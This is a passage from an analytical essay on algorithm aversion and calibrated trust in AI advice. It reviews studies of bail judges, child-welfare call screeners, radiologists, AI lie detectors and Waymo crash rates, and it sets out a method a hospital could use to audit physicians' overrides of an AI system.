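We should examine these people's evidence before calling them gullible, just as we should before accusing anyone of algorithm aversion. The questions were tricky, and 45% of the answers participants had given with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Someone who knew this would have had good reason to listen to an adviser who disagreed. Even the 61% in Experiment 1 may include some reasonable people. Suppose a participant starts out as confident in chatbots as if she had seen one get nine answers right and one wrong. After four more wrong answers, the record is 9 right out of 14, or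 64%, which is enough to sway her when she is only 50% sure of her own answer. A participant who started without such a favorable opinion should have stopped listening.

But participants without feedback had some evidence that they failed to use. In Experiment 2, they rated the always-wrong adviser as mistaken more often than the always-right one, yet followed both about equally. In the early conversations of Experiment 3, arguments for false answers persuaded people 48% of the time, compared with 81% for true ones. People often recognized a bad argument without becoming warier of the adviser that made it. Jones and colleagues suggest that participants felt sure enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

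These percentages may not hold in other settings. Participants were not paid for correct answers, most were students at one American university, and everything happened in a single session. The adviser argued for whatever answer the researchers assigned it, whereas an ordinary chatbot's mistakes are seldom deliberate or constant. Physicians who work with one system for years may also notice patterns that nobody could see in five short conversations.

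Still, more experience does not replace feedback. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, had 418 people in the UK judge an AI's predictions about 15 skin lesions without learning the true diagnoses. Although participants earned a bonus for accurately estimating the quality of the predictions, their trust did not match the AI's performance more closely as they saw more cases. The set of lesions a participant saw also explained far more of the variation in the results than how the researchers had introduced the system.

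It is therefore unreasonable to expect users to calibrate their reliance on an AI unless somebody tells them when it was right. In a hospital, that is mostly the administrator's job. A physician working alone may even learn more about the system by overriding it. If she admits the man with chest pain, his tests will show whether the AI was right to call him low-risk, whereas she may never find out if she sends him home.

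Experiment 4 also included human advisers, who were other participants given the same instructions to persuade. Across all five conversations, people took the AI's side 83% of the time and a human's 65% of the time, which is the opposite of algorithm aversion. But in the fifth conversation, the AI's persuasion rate was 35 percentage points lower with a mixed record than with a perfect one, compared with 6 points lower for human advisers. This difference could mean that people treated the AI more harshly, or that the human advisers argued poorly even when they were right, so a good record did little for them.

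### How the frameworks compare with aversion research

Research on calibrated trust has two advantages over research on algorithm aversion. It treats too little and too much reliance alike as errors, so a study could find either. It also states the standard it uses to judge reliance. When Guo and colleagues say that someone under-relies, a reader can see which score she should have achieved and what she would have needed to know to achieve it, while many claims of aversion don't specify either.

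In the 2015 experiments, participants faced the choice that defines the baseline, and those who bet on themselves picked the lower-scoring option. But they could not choose case by case, so the experiments do not show whether people can tell when a model is likely to be wrong, as a physician tries to do when overriding the system for some patients.

Researchers can use these methods only where they know the correct answers and what people thought before they saw the AI's advice. They can easily get both with quiz questions. But a company that rejects an applicant never finds out how well she would have done the job, and records of real overrides often lack the person's first opinion. Even when nobody knows the right answer, researchers can show that people treat a human and an algorithm differently, as they did in the experiments with identical advice under two labels.

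Most of these studies also count only correct answers. Guo and colleagues allow for any scoring rule, and the choice of rule can change whether a physician should follow the AI or override it. Suppose 3 in 100 patients whom the AI would send home are having heart attacks, and the physician considers a missed heart attack 49 times as bad as an unnecessary admission. Sending all 100 home is right 97 times but causes 3 × 49, or 147, units of harm. Admitting them all is right only 3 times but causes 97 units. If she cannot tell these patients apart, she should override the AI every time, although she would score only 3% in a study that counted correct answers. Other considerations, such as privacy or who is responsible for a mistake, are harder to score.

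The administrator can apply the method in her own hospital by having physicians record their judgment before they see the AI's, following up every patient, and comparing the results wherever the two disagreed. She would need many cases. In the example with 100 disagreements, the finding that the physician should always have followed the AI depends on the 40 patients for whom the physician kept her own answer. The physician was right about 18 of them and the AI about 22, a difference that could easily be luck. If the AI were still right in 55% of such overrides, it would take nearly 400 of them to make chance an unlikely explanation.

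## Judge overrides by their results

Suppose two physicians each override 20 of the AI system's last 100 recommendations about chest pain, so the administrator sees the same 20% override rate for both. Later tests show that the first physician was right in 14 of those 20 cases and the second in 6, with the AI right in the rest. By overriding the AI, the first physician made eight fewer mistakes than the AI would have, and the second made eight more.

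Evaluating an override requires knowing what would have happened if the person had followed the AI. Researchers call this the counterfactual, and it is often unknown. When a physician admits a patient against the AI's advice, tests can reveal it. But when a judge jails a defendant whom an algorithm would have released, nobody finds out how the defendant would have behaved. Studies of overrides differ mainly in how they deal with this missing information.

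### Judges who overrode a risk score

Bail judges decide whether defendants wait for trial at home or in jail. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 62 of these judges in a large mid-Atlantic city, using 37,855 cases from 2016 to 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk from facts such as age and criminal record, then recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 18% of its recommendations overall (12% of those to release and 54% of those to detain).

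A judge may override the algorithm because she is more lenient than the people who set its threshold, which is not a mistake about risk. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked what would have happened if the algorithm had released the 80% it rated safest. Their measure is

*M*(judge) − *M*(algorithm),

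where *M* is the share of released defendants who missed a court date or whom police arrested for a new crime. A positive difference means that the judge released riskier people than the algorithm would have.

Court records contain the first term but not the second, because the algorithm would have released some people whom the judge detained. The researchers could estimate the second term because the court assigned defendants to judges largely at random within a given shift, so the judges saw similar defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score, and the misconduct rate among the people they released is close to what it would be for that whole group. The researchers plotted the misconduct rate among the defendants each judge released against that judge's release rate, then extended the line to a release rate of 100%.

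By this estimate, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69% did worse than they would have by picking the same number of defendants at random. On average, the judges' choices raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. A judge's override rate did not predict which group she was in.

The better and worse judges treated the facts in the algorithm much alike but used other information differently. The worse judges were harder on defendants who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact predicted much. They also became stricter with unrelated defendants after hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had allegedly committed a serious violent crime. Their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate hardly changed.

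The 90% figure depends on extending the line. Without any assumption about how the detained defendants would have behaved, the share of judges who did worse could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. But when the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge, and made the assumptions most favorable to the judges about the remaining defendants, the share was still at least 87%. The estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to show reliably how well any one judge's overrides turned out.

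Accuracy was a fair standard here because the law required these judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. They also usually decided from a written report, before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes. A physician who examines her patient has a better chance of learning something that isn't in the algorithm's data.

### Call workers and a faulty score

Call workers at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that uses public records about the family to score each report's risk from 1 to 20. It labels some high-scoring reports "mandatory," but a worker can still close one without investigating if a supervisor approves. The county later discovered that some database queries had returned zeros in place of a family's real history, so workers had sometimes seen the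 wrong score.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores to show what the tool would have advised if it had worked. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and around 30% of the others. The results supported these choices, since more than half of the investigated families whose score had been too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the other investigated families. Workers also investigated 66% of all reports with the "mandatory" label but only 57% of those that had it by mistake.

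The workers took the tool into account, though an outsider who saw them close a third of the "mandatory" reports might have called them averse to algorithms. After the tool arrived, they still investigated about 45% of all reports, but they investigated 71% of those with a truly high score, up from 58%.

The corrected score is a weaker standard than a real outcome because it is also a prediction, so a worker who agreed with it was not necessarily right about the child. The recalculation also included some changes made to the records after the call, such as a new suspect. The pattern was much weaker for scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale.

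The workers may not have noticed that any scores were wrong. If they always gave some weight to the call and the family's records, they would have departed from wrong scores more often than from right ones anyway. They could open those records themselves and see the history that the tool had missed. The study is therefore good evidence for letting people override a tool when they have their own access to the facts, but it does not show that the workers could have made better decisions than the tool when it was working properly.

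### Radiologists who gave an AI too little weight

An experiment can directly measure what people would have concluded without AI. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists estimate the probability of various conditions from chest X-rays. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's predictions and the patient's clinical history. Some radiologists read the same X-rays both with and without the AI's predictions.

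The AI saw only the X-ray, yet it was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Its predictions reduced the average gap between their estimates and its own by 18%, but did not make their estimates more accurate on average, while the clinical history did.

Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with someone who follows Bayes' rule. In their model,

log(final odds) = *b* × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction) + *d* × log(odds from the radiologist's own reading).

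For someone who follows Bayes' rule, *b* and *d* both equal 1. For the radiologists, the best estimates were 0.26 for *b*, the weight on the AI's evidence, and 0.88 for *d*, the weight on their own reading. Suppose a radiologist's own reading puts the chance of a condition at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and the AI provides independent evidence that multiplies the odds by 16. Bayes' rule would put her at 4 to 1, or 80%. With the estimated weights, she ends up at about 38%.

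If this had been the only mistake, seeing the AI's predictions would still have helped, though less than it should have. But the radiologists also treated the predictions as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. Suppose a faint shadow leads a radiologist to put the chance of a condition at 40%. The AI usually gives about 50% for X-rays that look this way to her, but this time it gives 30%. She should lower her estimate, because 30% is less than she should have expected. But if only 10% of patients have the condition, she may treat 30% as further evidence for it and raise her estimate. According to the researchers' model, this mistake would push radiologists in the wrong direction in 22.5% of cases. It helps explain why the AI's predictions made them less accurate when the AI was unsure. Those losses canceled out the gains from cases where the AI was confident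 that a condition was absent.

The radiologists gave the AI too little weight by this standard, but they may not have been averse to it. Only 16% thought it was inaccurate. Nobody received the same predictions from a human colleague, so we can't tell from the experiment whether they were reluctant to follow an AI in particular or any second opinion. The experiment also measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, because most of these conditions have no definitive test. A participant who noticed something that all five missed would be counted as wrong.

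The results also suggest dividing cases between radiologists and the AI instead of persuading radiologists to trust it. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that it would be best to leave most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see its prediction. Pranav Rajpurkar, a co-author, and the physician Eric Topol also called for a clear separation of roles in an editorial announced by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025).

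### Reluctance to accuse

People may have a particular reason to hesitate when following an AI means accusing someone. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, asked 373 people to read short accounts of events such as car accidents and rate how truthful each one was. Next to each account, participants saw a rating from what they believed was an AI lie detector. The researchers had invented the detector, making it right 89% of the time for one group and 54% for the other, and they told participants how accurate it was.

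The accurate version of the AI reached an AUC of 0.90 at telling true accounts from lies, while people who saw its ratings reached only 0.76. Participants would have done better by copying the AI, though AUC doesn't measure the percentage of correct answers.

When the accurate AI indicated a lie, people rated the statement an average of 17 points more truthful than the AI did on a 100-point scale. When it indicated the truth, they rated the statement only about 3 points less truthful than the AI did. If people had only discounted the AI, the two gaps should have been about equal. The figures fit a discount of about 10 points in either direction, plus a lean of about 7 points toward believing the writer. With the inaccurate AI, the gaps were about 22 and 8 points, which implies a larger discount of 15 points and the same lean of 7.

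People seem to have been reluctant to accuse, but a uniform reluctance cannot explain the lower AUC. The AUC depends only on the order of the ratings, so it would not change if everyone rated every account 7 points more truthful. Reluctance would lower the AUC only if it varied between people or accounts. Participants' own guesses about which accounts sounded true are a likelier cause, since earlier research found that people detect lies about as well as chance. Even participants who had the accurate AI rated their own performance slightly above the AI's, and people with a higher opinion of themselves departed further from its ratings. This is better evidence of an error than most findings of aversion, because participants knew how accurate the AI was.

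Caution about accusing someone can still be reasonable. When 11 in 100 of an AI's accusations are false, a person with no other evidence should reject them if she considers a false accusation more than about eight times as bad as a missed lie. The participants were not told of any consequences for the writers, so the experiment cannot show how much worry about false accusations affected their decisions.

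### Overriding to look skilled

A worker who believes an algorithm forecasts better than she does may still override it to protect her career. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) shows how this can be rational. In the model, a worker forecasts which of two equally likely outcomes will occur. She has her own information, and both she and her manager see an algorithm's forecast. A high-skill worker is more accurate than the algorithm, and a low-skill worker is less accurate. Only the worker knows her type, and she wants her manager to think she is high-skill.

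The employer wants low-skill workers to follow the algorithm and high-skill workers to follow their own information. But if they all did, any override would show that a worker was high-skill, and low-skill workers would start overriding too. In Weitzner's equilibrium, low-skill workers therefore sometimes override the algorithm.

For example, suppose low-skill workers are right 60% of the time, the algorithm 70% and high-skill workers 90%, and the two types of worker are equally common. When a low-skill worker disagrees with the algorithm, the algorithm has a 61% chance of being right. In the model, she still overrides it in about 78% of disagreements. Her forecasts are right about 62% of the time, compared with 70% if she always followed the algorithm. The extra mistakes hurt the employer, but overriding lets her keep some chance of being taken for a high-skill worker.

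The worker in this model does not distrust the algorithm, so teaching her about its accuracy would not help. Weitzner cites a study in which patients gave lower ratings to doctors who used computerized recommendations, which suggests that the worry about appearances is realistic. But the manager in the model judges the worker on a single forecast. A real manager with a long record of the worker's results could judge her skill directly, and would no longer be impressed by an override that turned out badly.

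Concern for reputation can also make people follow an algorithm. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that bail judges facing a competitive election became much more likely just before the vote to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. The judges returned to their usual behavior soon afterward, and defendants' misconduct hardly changed.

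### A model that workers could inspect

People may override a model more when they can see how it works. MIT Sloan's *What is algorithmic aversion?* describes an experiment at Tapestry, a company that owns several lifestyle brands, where product allocators decide how many items to send to each store. Some allocators received recommendations from a model they could interpret, and others from one they could not. They were more reluctant to accept advice from the model they could interpret. The researchers found that allocators who could examine a model's workings sometimes found reasons to overrule it. Allocators were more willing to accept the other model's recommendations because they knew their peers had helped develop and test it.

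MIT Sloan calls this reluctance algorithmic aversion, and its definition does not require the algorithm to be better than the person. Its account includes no sales figures, so we can't tell whether the overrides helped. If they raised sales, the allocators were using the model's transparency as its designers presumably hoped, but if sales fell, they were finding faults that did not matter. The allocators who accepted more advice had a sensible reason, because testing by knowledgeable colleagues is evidence of quality, but they were also less likely to catch a mistake.

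### How to audit overrides

The administrator can borrow the method of these studies, but she cannot use their findings to judge her own physicians. The AI systems in them are also a poor guide to those of 2026. The bail algorithm added up points, the child-welfare tool dates from 2016, the X-ray model was published in 2019, and the lie detector was fictitious.

1. **Record each case as it happens.** Besides the physician's own first judgment, the log should include the AI's recommendation and version, the final decision, and a short reason for any override.

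2. **Choose the outcome and its costs in advance.** For chest pain, the outcome might be a heart attack within 30 days. The hospital also has to decide how many unnecessary admissions are worth one missed heart attack. If it decides this after seeing the results, it can make either side look good.

3. **Find out what happened to everyone.** Staff can call patients who went home. Where no clear outcome exists, specialists can review the case without knowing what the AI or the physician recommended. If the hospital hides the AI's recommendation in a random share of cases, it can also learn how physicians do without it. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, provide a statistical framework for comparing people alone, AI alone, and people with AI.

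4. **Compare the physician and the AI at the same level of caution.** If she admits 40% of patients, compare her with the AI at a threshold where it would also admit 40%. Otherwise the audit may mistake a different view of acceptable risk for poor judgment. Whether her level of caution is right is a separate question, which depends on the costs in step 2.

5. **Check a random sample of the recommendations she accepted.** A physician whose overrides are all correct may still be missing most of the AI's mistakes.

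6. **Allow for luck.** Suppose 20 physicians each make 20 overrides and have an even chance of being right each time. There is about a 70% chance that at least one of them will be right 14 times or more, like the first physician at the start of this section. The hospital should check whether the same people do well in both an earlier and a later period. When Angelova and colleagues did this with the bail judges, the correlation between the two periods was 0.64 after they accounted for statistical noise.

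7. **Group the overrides by reason.** "The patient looked gray and was sweating" may turn out to be a good reason, and "he lives far away" a bad one. A cluster of overrides for similar patients may also reveal a fault in the AI's data, like the one in Allegheny County.

8. **Look for the cause of bad overrides before calling them aversion.** The physician may never have learned how her earlier overrides turned out, or she may work for a department head who thinks less of people who agree with the computer.

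9. **Repeat the audit when the AI changes.** Suppose a physician overrides half of the AI's mistakes and 5% of its correct recommendations. If the AI is wrong in 200 of 1,000 cases, she makes 100 good overrides and 40 bad ones. If a new version is wrong in only 20 cases, and she is just as good at telling its mistakes from its correct answers, she makes 10 good overrides and 49 bad ones. Her overrides now do more harm than good, although her skill has not changed.

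## Weigh reasons that are not about accuracy

Suppose an audit of overrides, which counts heart attacks and unnecessary admissions, shows that the AI system judges chest pain better than the physician does. The patient may accept this and still want the physician to decide whether he goes home, because he can argue with her and knows who will answer for a mistake. More accuracy figures will not change his mind, since he does not dispute them. But people can also use such reasons to hide a dislike of machines, so a reader has to ask both whether the reason is sound and whether it is the real one.

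### Causes of aversion that are also reasons

Sunstein and Gaffe list twelve causes of algorithm aversion. Some come from a person's needs and self-image, such as a wish for control, moral discomfort, pride in special skills, or habit. Others come from unease with technology or from not understanding how algorithms work. The rest concern the task. The person may think it unsuitable for an algorithm, have great confidence in a particular human, or believe the algorithm ignores something important.

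Sunstein and Gaffe describe three causes of algorithm aversion as reasonable, at least in some cases. People may want to run their own lives even if they choose less well. They may have found a human who outperforms the algorithm, or noticed a factor that it neglects. Confidence in a skilled human is a claim about accuracy, which the earlier checks cover. A neglected factor may not concern accuracy, because an algorithm can accurately measure the wrong thing. Sunstein and Gaffe imagine a program that correctly identifies a company's best performers for promotion but doesn't account for whether they would drive their colleagues away. An executive could agree that it picked the best performers and still overrule it for that reason.

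Sunstein and Gaffe are more doubtful about moral discomfort. Someone may feel that only a human should decide on bail or on treatment for a critically ill patient, and they suggest that this feeling may be an unexamined rule of thumb. If it is strongest for grave decisions, people will reject better algorithms where mistakes do the most harm. That is a fair worry, but a moral judgment can be right even if it starts as a feeling. The person who holds it should be able to say what a human decision would add. Two good answers are that people can contest a human decision and that somebody is answerable for it, though neither has its own entry in their list.

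### Keeping control

People may value control because they enjoy choosing, want responsibility for their own lives, or hope to learn from their mistakes. Planning a vacation is part of the fun, so a traveler loses something by leaving it to software, even if the software would plan a better trip. This reason is sound only if the decision is the person's own to make. Sunstein and Gaffe point out that it applies to a choice between one's own judgment and an algorithm's, not between an algorithm and another human. A patient who had no say in his physician's decision loses no control if an AI makes it instead. The physician can't justify keeping the decision because she enjoys choosing, since her patient bears the consequences.

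A very small amount of control over a model's forecasts can be enough to persuade people to use it. In later experiments, Dietvorst and colleagues asked people to forecast the percentile ranks of 20 high school seniors on a math test. Participants could bet on their own forecasts or on those of a statistical model, knowing that the model was off by 17.5 points on average. Among 288 people in the laboratory, 32% of those who had to accept the model's forecasts unchanged chose the model, compared with 76% of those who could adjust each forecast by up to 10 points. The researchers then varied the size of the permitted adjustment in an online experiment with 816 people.

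| Permitted adjustment | Chose the model | Average adjustment by those who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | None |
| Up to 2 points | 68% | 1.3 points |
| Up to 5 points | 71% | 2.6 points |
| Up to 10 points | 71% | 5.0 points |

Adjusting a forecast by 2 points can improve it by 2 points at most, which is little when the typical miss is 17.5 points. Being allowed such a small adjustment gave people who thought they were much better than the model no accuracy-based reason to change their minds. Many of these people therefore seem to have wanted some say over the forecasts rather than the power to correct large mistakes.

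People who could adjust a model's forecasts made smaller errors than people who could not, because more of them used the model. More freedom to adjust the forecasts helped less. In an airline task with 1,040 people, 77% chose the model if they could change half of its forecasts by any amount, compared with 47% if they could change none, but the two groups' forecasts were about equally accurate.

A person who rejects a take-it-or-leave-it tool may therefore be objecting to the terms, and a hospital could offer its physicians better ones. But the experiment also raises doubt about whether people want real control. Participants did not find 10 points much more attractive than 2, as they should have if they wanted real influence. A designer could exploit this by adding a dial that has almost no effect.

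In *Beyond Algorithm Aversion*, Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025) measured how people trade control against better results. Participants rated their preference between a human expert and an algorithm from 1 (definitely the human) to 7 (definitely the algorithm). For each adviser, either the participant had the final say or the adviser acted automatically, and the promised result was either good or poorer. The last two columns show how much of the variation in the ratings came from the promised results and how much from control, each summed across the two advisers.

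| Decision | Participants | Promised result | Due to results | Due to control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investing, imagined | 211 | 21% or 3% profit | 46% | 3% |
| Investing £1 of real money | 210 | 21% or 3% profit | 46% | Under 1% |
| Finding a date, imagined | 210 | 95% or 75% accurate match | 18% | 28% |

In the imagined investment, participants moved 2.4 points toward the algorithm when it promised the higher profit, but only 0.5 points when they kept the final say. With real money, having the final say had no detectable effect. In the dating scenario, the final say shifted preferences by 1.7 points and the more accurate match by 1.3. Whether the adviser was a human or a machine mattered much less. People had no clear overall preference in either investment experiment and only a slight preference for the human in dating.

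Some of the contrast may come from the size of the gain, because a sevenfold difference in profit is more tempting than a rise from 75% to 95% accuracy. People also give up little by letting someone else invest a pound that the researchers gave them. Still, the pattern makes sense. Control is a stronger reason for refusal when the decision is part of living one's own life, as choosing a partner is, than when the goal is profit, which is useful whoever makes it.

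### A hearing, an answerable person and individual attention

Wanting to be able to contest a decision is a sound reason to prefer a human if the human alternative offers a better chance to change the outcome. Suppose a bank's software rejects a loan applicant because it has confused her record with that of someone with the same name. She needs to see the record and reach a person who can reverse the decision. The software's average accuracy doesn't help her if the bank provides neither, but with both she may be better off than with a loan officer who gives no reasons.

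When an AI makes a mistake, somebody should have to explain it, compensate the victim and keep it from happening again. This is a reason to object to the AI only if using it makes such a person harder to find. A hospital can accept these duties for an AI's recommendations just as it does for its staff. The objection is strong if the vendor disclaims liability and the physician says she only followed the computer. Sunstein and Gaffe note that some employees may welcome algorithms because they can shift blame onto the algorithms, and the people who depend on those employees have reason to object.

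People also object that an algorithm treats them as an average. Sunstein and Gaffe consider this complaint valid where a person's own values matter so much that even an average for people like her is too crude. A program can rank names by popularity, for example, without identifying the one that feels right to a child's parents. The complaint is weaker if the human would ignore the same things, as a clerk would when applying a fixed checklist in five minutes.

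### Fearing rare, severe errors

An AI can make fewer mistakes than people do and still cause more harm. Suppose that in 10,000 cases it makes 200 minor errors and one severe error as bad as 500 minor ones. The total harm is equivalent to 700 minor errors. Physicians make 400 minor errors per 10,000 cases but only one severe error per 100,000, so their total averages 400 + 50, or 450, per 10,000 cases. A trial of 3,000 cases would probably make the AI look better, because it has about a 74% chance of including none of the AI's severe errors.

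Fear of disastrous AI errors is warranted only if there is some reason to expect worse errors from the machine than from people, such as a single fault that would affect every hospital using it on the same day. Imagining a disaster is not enough, since people make disastrous mistakes too. Evidence can also show that the machine avoids severe errors even better than minor ones.

### Healthy distrust of the operator

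Besides objecting to how an AI makes decisions, people may doubt that its operator shares their interests. *Healthy distrust in AI systems* (Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues, 2025) uses "healthy distrust" for a justified, careful stance toward uses of AI that conflict with a person's autonomy or legitimate interests. The paper describes a hypothetical system, certified by independent agencies, that estimates someone's risk of many illnesses. A health insurer uses its scores to raise premiums or refuse coverage.

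Paaßen and colleagues suggest three reasons a customer could justifiably distrust this system. The company would profit from overestimating her risk, even if it does not do so. She cannot see well enough how the system produces her score. And perhaps a machine should never make a decision with such high stakes.

Greater accuracy could make an insurance customer worse off. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers and expects 900 of them to cost $1,000 each and the other 100 to cost $11,000 each. If it cannot tell them apart, it must charge everyone $2,000 to break even. With a perfect risk score, it could charge each customer her own expected cost. Total costs would stay the same, but a high-risk customer would pay $9,000 more and a low-risk customer $1,000 less. The high-risk customer therefore has reason to fear the system because it is accurate. Whether to judge her distrust by her interests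 or by those of the other customers is a separate question.

The three grounds differ in strength. The incentive to overcharge gives her a reason to be watchful, but not to believe that this particular score is wrong. If outside auditors regularly compared the scores with actual claims, much of that concern would go away. Her lack of insight into the score matters most if it prevents her from correcting a mistake. The claim that a machine should never decide needs a separate argument, because a human employee of the same insurer would have the same incentive. Her distrust should also depend on how the score is used. If her own physician used it to choose her screening tests, she might reasonably welcome it.

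Paaßen and colleagues draw on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who distinguished a risk, which people take by their own decision, from a danger, which comes from outside. The insurer takes a risk when it adopts the system, but the customer faces a danger because she does not decide whether to rely on the score. It therefore makes little sense to accuse her of relying on it too little, though she can question the insurer that uses it.

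Even people who use an algorithm themselves may have different interests from its operator. Sunstein and Gaffe discuss a study of ride-sharing drivers who often ignored an algorithm's advice about where to find passengers, especially when it conflicted with their experience. The designers built the algorithm to make the best use of all drivers together, not to maximize any one driver's income. Sunstein and Gaffe still think following it was probably best for many, perhaps most, drivers. But a driver who earned more by ignoring it was not making a mistake.

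### What it costs to refuse a safer machine

In *Robophobia*, Woods (2022) argues that people ask whether a machine has flaws when they should ask whether it does better than the current method. He writes that we accept enormous risks from other people and almost none from machines. He thinks it would be a mistake to reject self-driving cars because of a single fatal accident. He calls this bias robophobia and opposes it because it harms people, whether or not robots deserve fair treatment.

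He does not deny that algorithms can worsen racial inequality, or that some patients benefit from a human doctor who treats them with dignity. But he wants us to compare algorithms with humans on each point. A doctor's unconscious bias, for example, can make her worse than an algorithm at diagnosing patients from underrepresented groups.

The argument is strongest when the refusal harms somebody else. A man who insists on planning his own vacation spoils only his own week. If a city keeps a safer driver off its streets, the victims include pedestrians who had no say. They have no control over human drivers either, so the wish for control gives them no reason to prefer one. The number of extra crashes is

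(human crash rate − machine crash rate) × miles driven.

Anyone who defends the refusal has to show that something else is worth that number.

Self-driving cars are a good test because records exist for both kinds of driver. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs driverless taxis. Loupia (2026) reported in September, in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, that Waymo's latest figures cover 271 million driverless miles. Waymo reports on its safety page that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over the same distance (841 fewer) and 95% fewer serious-injury crashes (55 fewer). That implies about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,025, or 3.1 fewer per million miles. In an earlier update, Waymo (2026) counted crashes regardless of fault and found 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians.

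Waymo produced these numbers itself. Its researchers also wrote the peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which used human figures for the same types of vehicles and roads in the same places. But Waymo sells rides, so it has an incentive to choose flattering comparisons, and an outside check is valuable.

In *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit that auto insurers fund, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared the crash rates of Waymo's cars and human drivers. They read descriptions of crashes involving driverless cars and picked out those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They then compared Waymo's rate with that of police-reported crashes among human drivers in the same areas and years. Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human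 drivers had 4.06, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

The check was not fully independent, because Teoh and colleagues used Waymo's mileage and companies' own crash reports, and they had to judge which crashes counted. But they found 64 that did in about 50 million driverless miles, compared with about 203 expected at the human rate. For injuries, IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* gives a reduction of 81%, almost the same as Waymo's own 82%. The overall crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, but the sample was small.

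These results cover only city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, as Quartz (2026) notes. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) suggests that the gap might be smaller if Waymo compared its cars only with new ones that have modern driver assistance. Deaths are also much rarer than serious injuries, so 271 million miles are too few to estimate precisely how many lives the cars save. But serious injuries fell by more than injuries overall, which does not fit the fear of rare, severe errors.

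Streetsblog SF's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) accepts the IIHS result but calls "safer than humans" an unlivable standard. That is a good reason to demand safer streets from everyone, but not to prefer human drivers, who are less safe.

On the roads where Waymo operates, then, Woods is right that refusal does serious harm. If people in those cities drove a billion miles that Waymo could have driven as safely as its past miles, its figures imply about 3,100 extra injury crashes, including about 200 with serious injuries. The harm would still be serious if the true difference were half as large.

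Many people are still afraid to ride in self-driving cars. In 2017, the American drivers' organization AAA found that 78% of people were afraid to (Gajanan, 2017, *Majority of Americans Fear Riding in Self-Driving Cars, Poll Finds*). *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (F&I and Showroom, 2025) put the figure among drivers at 61% in January 2025, down from 66% a year earlier. *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* (Puma) reports that 13% would trust such a vehicle, up from 9%. Few Americans have ridden in one. Batur and Pendyala surveyed 8,567 adults in February and March 2026 and found that about one in fourteen had.

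These surveys do not show that six in ten drivers are robophobic in Woods's sense. AAA asked about self-driving vehicles in general, while the IIHS results apply only to the Waymo cars studied. The drivers also answered a year and a half before those results came out. Someone in a snowy rural county still has no comparable evidence about her own roads.

### Three tests of a stated reason

People do not always give their real reason. A physician who overrides an AI to look skilled, for instance, is unlikely to say so. Three questions help show whether a stated reason is the real one.

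1. Does the person ask the same of humans? Someone who objects that an AI cannot explain itself should also object to a doctor who relies on a hunch.
2. Would she accept the cost? She should still hold to her reason when she knows how many extra mistakes it would cause and who would suffer from them.
3. Does the refusal end when somebody fixes the defect? The adjustable forecasts were a test of this kind. For more than two in five of those who refused the fixed model online, the lack of any say seems to have been the real obstacle.

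Suppose a woman asks her city council to ban driverless taxis because nobody would be answerable for a crash. She rides in ordinary taxis, where the police can charge a careless driver and an insurer pays the victims. She is applying the same standard to driverless taxis if she wants someone to bear that responsibility for them. But if she also demands an explanation every time the car brakes, she is holding it to a standard no human driver could meet.

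Next, the council tells her that, on Waymo's figures, keeping the taxis out means about three more injury crashes for every million miles that people drive instead. She may say that she accepts those extra crashes for the sake of a society in which someone is always accountable for an injury. Her reason is then probably sincere, but that does not make it sufficient. She can accept extra danger for herself, but a cyclist whom a human driver hits has not agreed to it.

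Finally, the council offers to license the taxis only if the company accepts liability for every crash its cars cause, carries insurance to pay for it, and names a manager who must explain serious crashes in public. If she drops her opposition, accountability was her real reason, and the council knows which terms to put in the license. She may still oppose the taxis because she doubts the city would enforce these terms. That is consistent with a concern for accountability if the city has a record of letting companies escape penalties.

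But if she believes the terms will hold and now objects that a computer cannot make eye contact with someone crossing the street, accountability was not her whole reason. That doesn't make her prejudiced, because people often have several reasons and begin with the one that is easiest to defend. The council should take the new objection seriously and show her the figures for pedestrians. If she responds to each good answer with another objection, it becomes more likely that she does not want a machine to drive.

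## Test explanations by fear, ignorance or prejudice

Suppose the woman still opposes driverless taxis after the city council has met her demand for accountability and shown her the figures for pedestrians. Something other than her stated reasons probably explains her opposition, and people usually suggest fear, ignorance or prejudice.

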